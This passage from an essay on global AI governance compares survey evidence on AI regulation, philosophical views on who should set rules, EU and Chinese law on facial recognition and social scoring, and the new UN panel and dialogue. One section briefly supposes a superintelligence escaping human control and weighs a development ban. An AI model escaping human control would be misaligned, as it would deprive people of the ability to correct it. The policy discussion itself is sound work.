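Other surveys also show support for both national and international rules without showing which people think should prevail when the two conflict. In the 47-country study by Gillespie and colleagues, 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 43% thought their country's existing laws were sufficient. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* adds that majorities in almost every country endorsed all forms of regulation.

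*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They chose international proposals only about 3 points more often than national ones, though the gap was larger for warfare than for policing or work.

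That small advantage came from Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. A global agreement on advanced AI would need these two countries most. A Fox News poll from May 2026 also found American registered voters evenly split, with 51% wanting the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanting it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting independently.

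The results from China are compatible with those of Gallego and colleagues, whose respondents chose only between international agreements. A person can prefer national rules and still think that, if there must be an agreement, the UN should lead it. People also found both arrangements tolerable. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, even the less popular options received average ratings above the scale's midpoint.

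Many Europeans have yet to form a view of AI. The polling firm Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the US, the UK and seven other European countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. An article in Social Europe concludes that these publics want rules rather than bans, but it doesn't give the percentage who support any particular rule.

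There is hardly any multi-country evidence on public support for an AI treaty or a ban on superintelligence. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which collects poll results, lists average support of about 60% for a treaty and 63% for a ban, but the questions behind each average all come from one country. The 16-country survey by Hampson and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. In it, 51% trusted AI built for narrow tasks, 46% trusted AI at about human level and 40% trusted AI able to surpass humans on nearly all tasks. Trust was lower for more capable AI, but only by 11 points, and a person who distrusts superintelligence may want strict testing rather than a ban.

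### Four views of who should decide

One answer is to require every country to respect certain human rights, while letting each add protections of its own. The main argument for this is that nobody chooses where to be born. A person whom the police follow because of their religion has the same complaint in any country, and needs protection most where the majority approves of the surveillance. Governments have already agreed to some of this on paper. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states, including China, adopted a recommendation that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

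That recommendation isn't binding, and governments can sign it while disagreeing about what counts as mass surveillance. The floor is hardest to defend when an informed public wants less protection than it guarantees. If two-thirds of a country's residents still approved of universal tracking after days of hearing both sides, outsiders who forbade it would be overruling their considered judgment about their own country. Defenders of the floor reply that the majority has no right to give up the other third's privacy.

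Supporters of state sovereignty would let each country make its own rules. Residents can put pressure on their own government much more easily than on an international body, and a bad rule does less damage in one country than it would worldwide. Many people also want control to stay in their own country. In the 15-country poll by Public First, more than three-quarters thought it important to keep their data there, according to The Next Web. But sovereignty protects people only if they can influence their own government. It does not protect a persecuted minority, and it gives people no say over AI built in another country that harms them.

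Support for sovereignty may also be less firm than it looks. Each year, Ipsos asks over 22,000 people in 31 countries whether international institutions should be able to enforce solutions to problems such as environmental damage. In *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?*, Hope and Damluji report that agreement rose in 2026 in nearly all of these countries, though the question didn't mention AI.

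John Rawls proposed a middle way in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that liberal societies should treat non-liberal peoples as equals if they are "decent". A decent people is not aggressive towards others and secures basic human rights, including life, freedom from slavery and some freedom of conscience. Its officials sincerely believe that its laws serve the common good, and they consult every group and give real answers to dissenters. It need not give everyone an equal vote, and it may reserve high office for members of one religion.

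On this view, other countries should tolerate a state that identifies everyone on camera if it protects those basic rights, hears objections and answers them. They may condemn and pressure a state that uses the same cameras to imprison a minority. Rawls also described "benevolent absolutisms", which respect human rights but give their people no meaningful part in political decisions. The society in Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator" would fit that description. Rawls thought such societies had a right to defend themselves, but he did not count them as decent.

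Critics object that Rawls puts toleration of peoples ahead of the interests of individuals. Someone who wants full freedom of speech in a decent but illiberal country gets little outside help, even though they would have that freedom in a liberal country next door. Rawls answered that outside pressure damages a people's self-respect and that decent societies can reform themselves. That answer is weaker where the government monitors people pervasively. Consultation means little if the government can see who meets whom, because people with serious objections may keep quiet, and officials could then sincerely believe that everyone agreed.

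The last option is for groups of like-minded countries to set rules without waiting for a global agreement. Companies that want to sell in a large market often adopt its rules elsewhere too, because making one product is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" after the EU's influence on other countries. Pew's figures suggest that more publics would welcome European rules than American or Chinese ones.

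However, people outside the EU have no vote on the rules that reach them through the Brussels effect, and only 26% of Brazilians trusted the EU to regulate AI. Blocs can also compete. In July 2025 the US published a plan based on deregulation and technological supremacy, and China announced its own initiative within days (Davutoğlu, *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*). Wyckoff (2026) reports in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. The Brussels effect is weakest for police technology, since a government that orders cameras for a whole city can pay for a version without the European safeguards.

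### European and Chinese law beside opinion

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. China regulates many of the same uses but permits more of them, especially by the state.

| Use | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Nobody may use AI to score people on their behaviour or character over time if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life | Governments may run social credit schemes, but central guidance since 2020 requires penalties to have a legal basis and be proportionate |
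| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Banned, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes | Allowed where public security requires it, with visible signs |
| Approval for live police use | A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, or soon afterwards in an emergency | No court has to approve |
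| Facial recognition by companies | Data protection law generally requires explicit consent | Since June 2025, companies must show a need for it and usually offer another way to prove identity, and may not put it in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms |

The European ban on live facial recognition doesn't cover national security, and police may run recorded footage through the same software under lighter conditions. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of the ban's exceptions, so a country can prohibit live facial recognition entirely. The Act therefore sets minimum restrictions for 27 countries, and each country can set stricter ones.

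Most Germans in the 2019 Ipsos survey wanted strict regulation of government facial recognition rather than a complete ban, and the law on police use roughly matches that view. Chinese respondents were even more likely than Germans to choose strict regulation, yet Chinese law requires no independent approval before police use the technology. Chinese law on companies' use is closer to public opinion. Three-quarters of respondents in an earlier Chinese survey wanted an alternative to showing their face, and the 2025 rules usually require one. On facial recognition, then, the two places differ more in their laws than in their survey answers.

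European law on social scoring may be stricter than European opinion. In Karpa and Rochlitz's experiment, about two-thirds of the Germans who had not read about possible misuse approved of a government platform that would punish lawbreakers. The European ban wouldn't necessarily cover such a platform if its punishments were proportionate. It also might not cover some Chinese social credit schemes, such as a list of people who have defied court judgments, which doesn't require AI or score anyone.

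### Three cases

Whether a rule should be global depends largely on whether the harm crosses borders, whether anyone can undo it, and whether people who object can contest it or leave. Each of the four views gives weight to at least one of these tests, though none includes exactly these three.

When a government uses facial recognition to identify people on its own streets, most of the harm falls on its residents. Some of the harm reaches people from other countries or living abroad, because the cameras also record visiting journalists and the government can use what it learns about a family to threaten a relative in exile. A later government can take down the cameras and delete the records, but it can't give back the years someone spent in prison because of a false match.

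These considerations alone would leave nearly all the decisions to each country, but countries differ greatly in what objectors can do. Where elections are free and courts are independent, opponents of the cameras can campaign against them, and a foreign ban would end that debate early. A persecuted minority may be unable to contest the cameras or leave the country, which is a reason for a global rule even if all the harm stays inside that country.

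Each country could decide whether its police may use live facial recognition and for which crimes. A global minimum standard would forbid tracking people because of their ethnicity, religion or political opinions, and would require someone independent of the police to hear complaints. This standard would be hard to enforce, because the governments most likely to break it are the least likely to admit inspectors. Other countries would have more control over what their own companies sell to those governments.

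Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. European companies sell it too. The EU's AI Act covers only systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there, so a European company can still export a system that European police could not lawfully use. A separate EU law lets governments block sales of surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression, but they have to identify the risk in each case.

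When a surveillance system is exported, the buyer's government has consented to it, but the people it will watch usually haven't, and they may never learn who built it or under what contract. The seller has some influence for a few years because it can stop providing updates and repairs, but it can't recover the cameras or the recordings. One country's refusal to sell may achieve little if a competitor takes the order, so export controls work much better if all the main sellers adopt them.

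The best objection to common controls is that they are paternalistic. A city with a high murder rate may want the same cameras London has, and its residents may support them. Kenyans trusted both China and the US more than their own country to regulate AI, so at least some of them might not mind a foreign supplier. Sellers could partly meet this objection by attaching conditions instead of refusing to sell. For example, they could require the buyer to log every search and let an independent court in the buyer's country read the log. If that country has no independent court, the seller has a good reason to refuse.

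**Developing superintelligence.** Superintelligence would affect every country, whoever built it. If it escaped human control, people probably couldn't reverse that or move out of its reach. On all three tests, the case for a global rule is therefore stronger here than in the other cases. How urgent the rule is depends on how likely a loss of control is, and experts disagree about that.

The Future of Life Institute has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has "public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026). The statement doesn't specify whose buy-in would count. If changing the rule required every country's agreement, a single country could keep a ban in force for everyone or, if there were no ban, prevent one. Requiring a majority of the world's people instead would avoid both vetoes, but nobody has asked them, and a country able to build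 superintelligence might ignore the result.

A prohibition also has drawbacks. Governments can lift a ban that proves unnecessary, but they might never regain control of a superintelligence, which is a strong argument for caution. Delay is also irreversible, though, for people who die waiting for a medicine that AI would have found. Enforcing the ban could require surveillance, as in Tegmark's "1984" scenario. Inspectors could limit this by checking large data centres and chip sales instead of watching individuals, for as long as building superintelligence takes a lot of specialised hardware.

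An agreement would not need to include every country at first. The leading developers are mostly in the US and China, so a verified agreement between those two would cover most of the relevant work. But about 190 other countries would then depend on a deal between two governments, and the public in each of the two trusts the other's government least. That is a reason to give a wider body some role in checking compliance, and Gallego and colleagues' results suggest that people in both countries would accept the UN in that role more readily than a rival.

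### What the UN has set up

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (unrelated to the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys of nearly the same name). Neither can make binding rules. The panel assesses evidence and must present its findings at every Dialogue, where governments, companies and other organisations discuss what to do.

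The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, which include the economy, security, human rights and people's autonomy. According to the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, scientists cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users. The panel also warned that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Waiting for publics to agree could also delay action until it is too late.

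The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with between 2,200 and more than 4,200 participants, depending on the count. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on an international law blog, compares the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Japan nor Türkiye mentioned human rights. Omitting human rights doesn't necessarily mean rejecting them, and the divide isn't simply between democracies and autocracies, since Japan is a democracy. The theme delegations shared most was access to AI technology.

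The co-chairs' summary came out in September. Its recurring themes include closing the gaps between countries in access to AI and protecting human rights and children, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. But the co-chairs noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027.

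Public opinion has no formal part in any of this, and neither body has to consult a survey or a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, organisations could send written submissions before the first Dialogue, and the opening day gave governments two hours of plenary time and other participants one.

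Connected by Data, a British campaign group, wants the public to have a say in global AI governance. Its 2024 report, *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence*, sets out five possible designs for citizens' assemblies on AI, one of which would review AI summits and scientific reports. In May 2026 it asked the UN for a permanent "Citizens' Track" alongside the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) argues that people around the world name many of the same hopes and fears about AI once they have had an informed discussion. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, adds that without public participation, efforts to govern AI will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash.

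Some of the public seems to want a body like this. When asked who should run a global AI wealth fund, most participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey chose a large representative council. An assembly could also provide the views of people who have heard objections to their first answer, which polls on AI rules lack. For example, it could judge the panel's report before governments settle on their common understandings.

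An assembly would still be a poor way to find out how countries differ. If 100 members were drawn in proportion to population, about 17 would come from China, 18 from India and four from the United States, and most countries would have no member. The organisers would choose the experts and the questions, which could influence the result as much as the wording of a poll does. Members from countries where dissent is dangerous would also be discussing surveillance with strangers, knowing their government might find out what they said.
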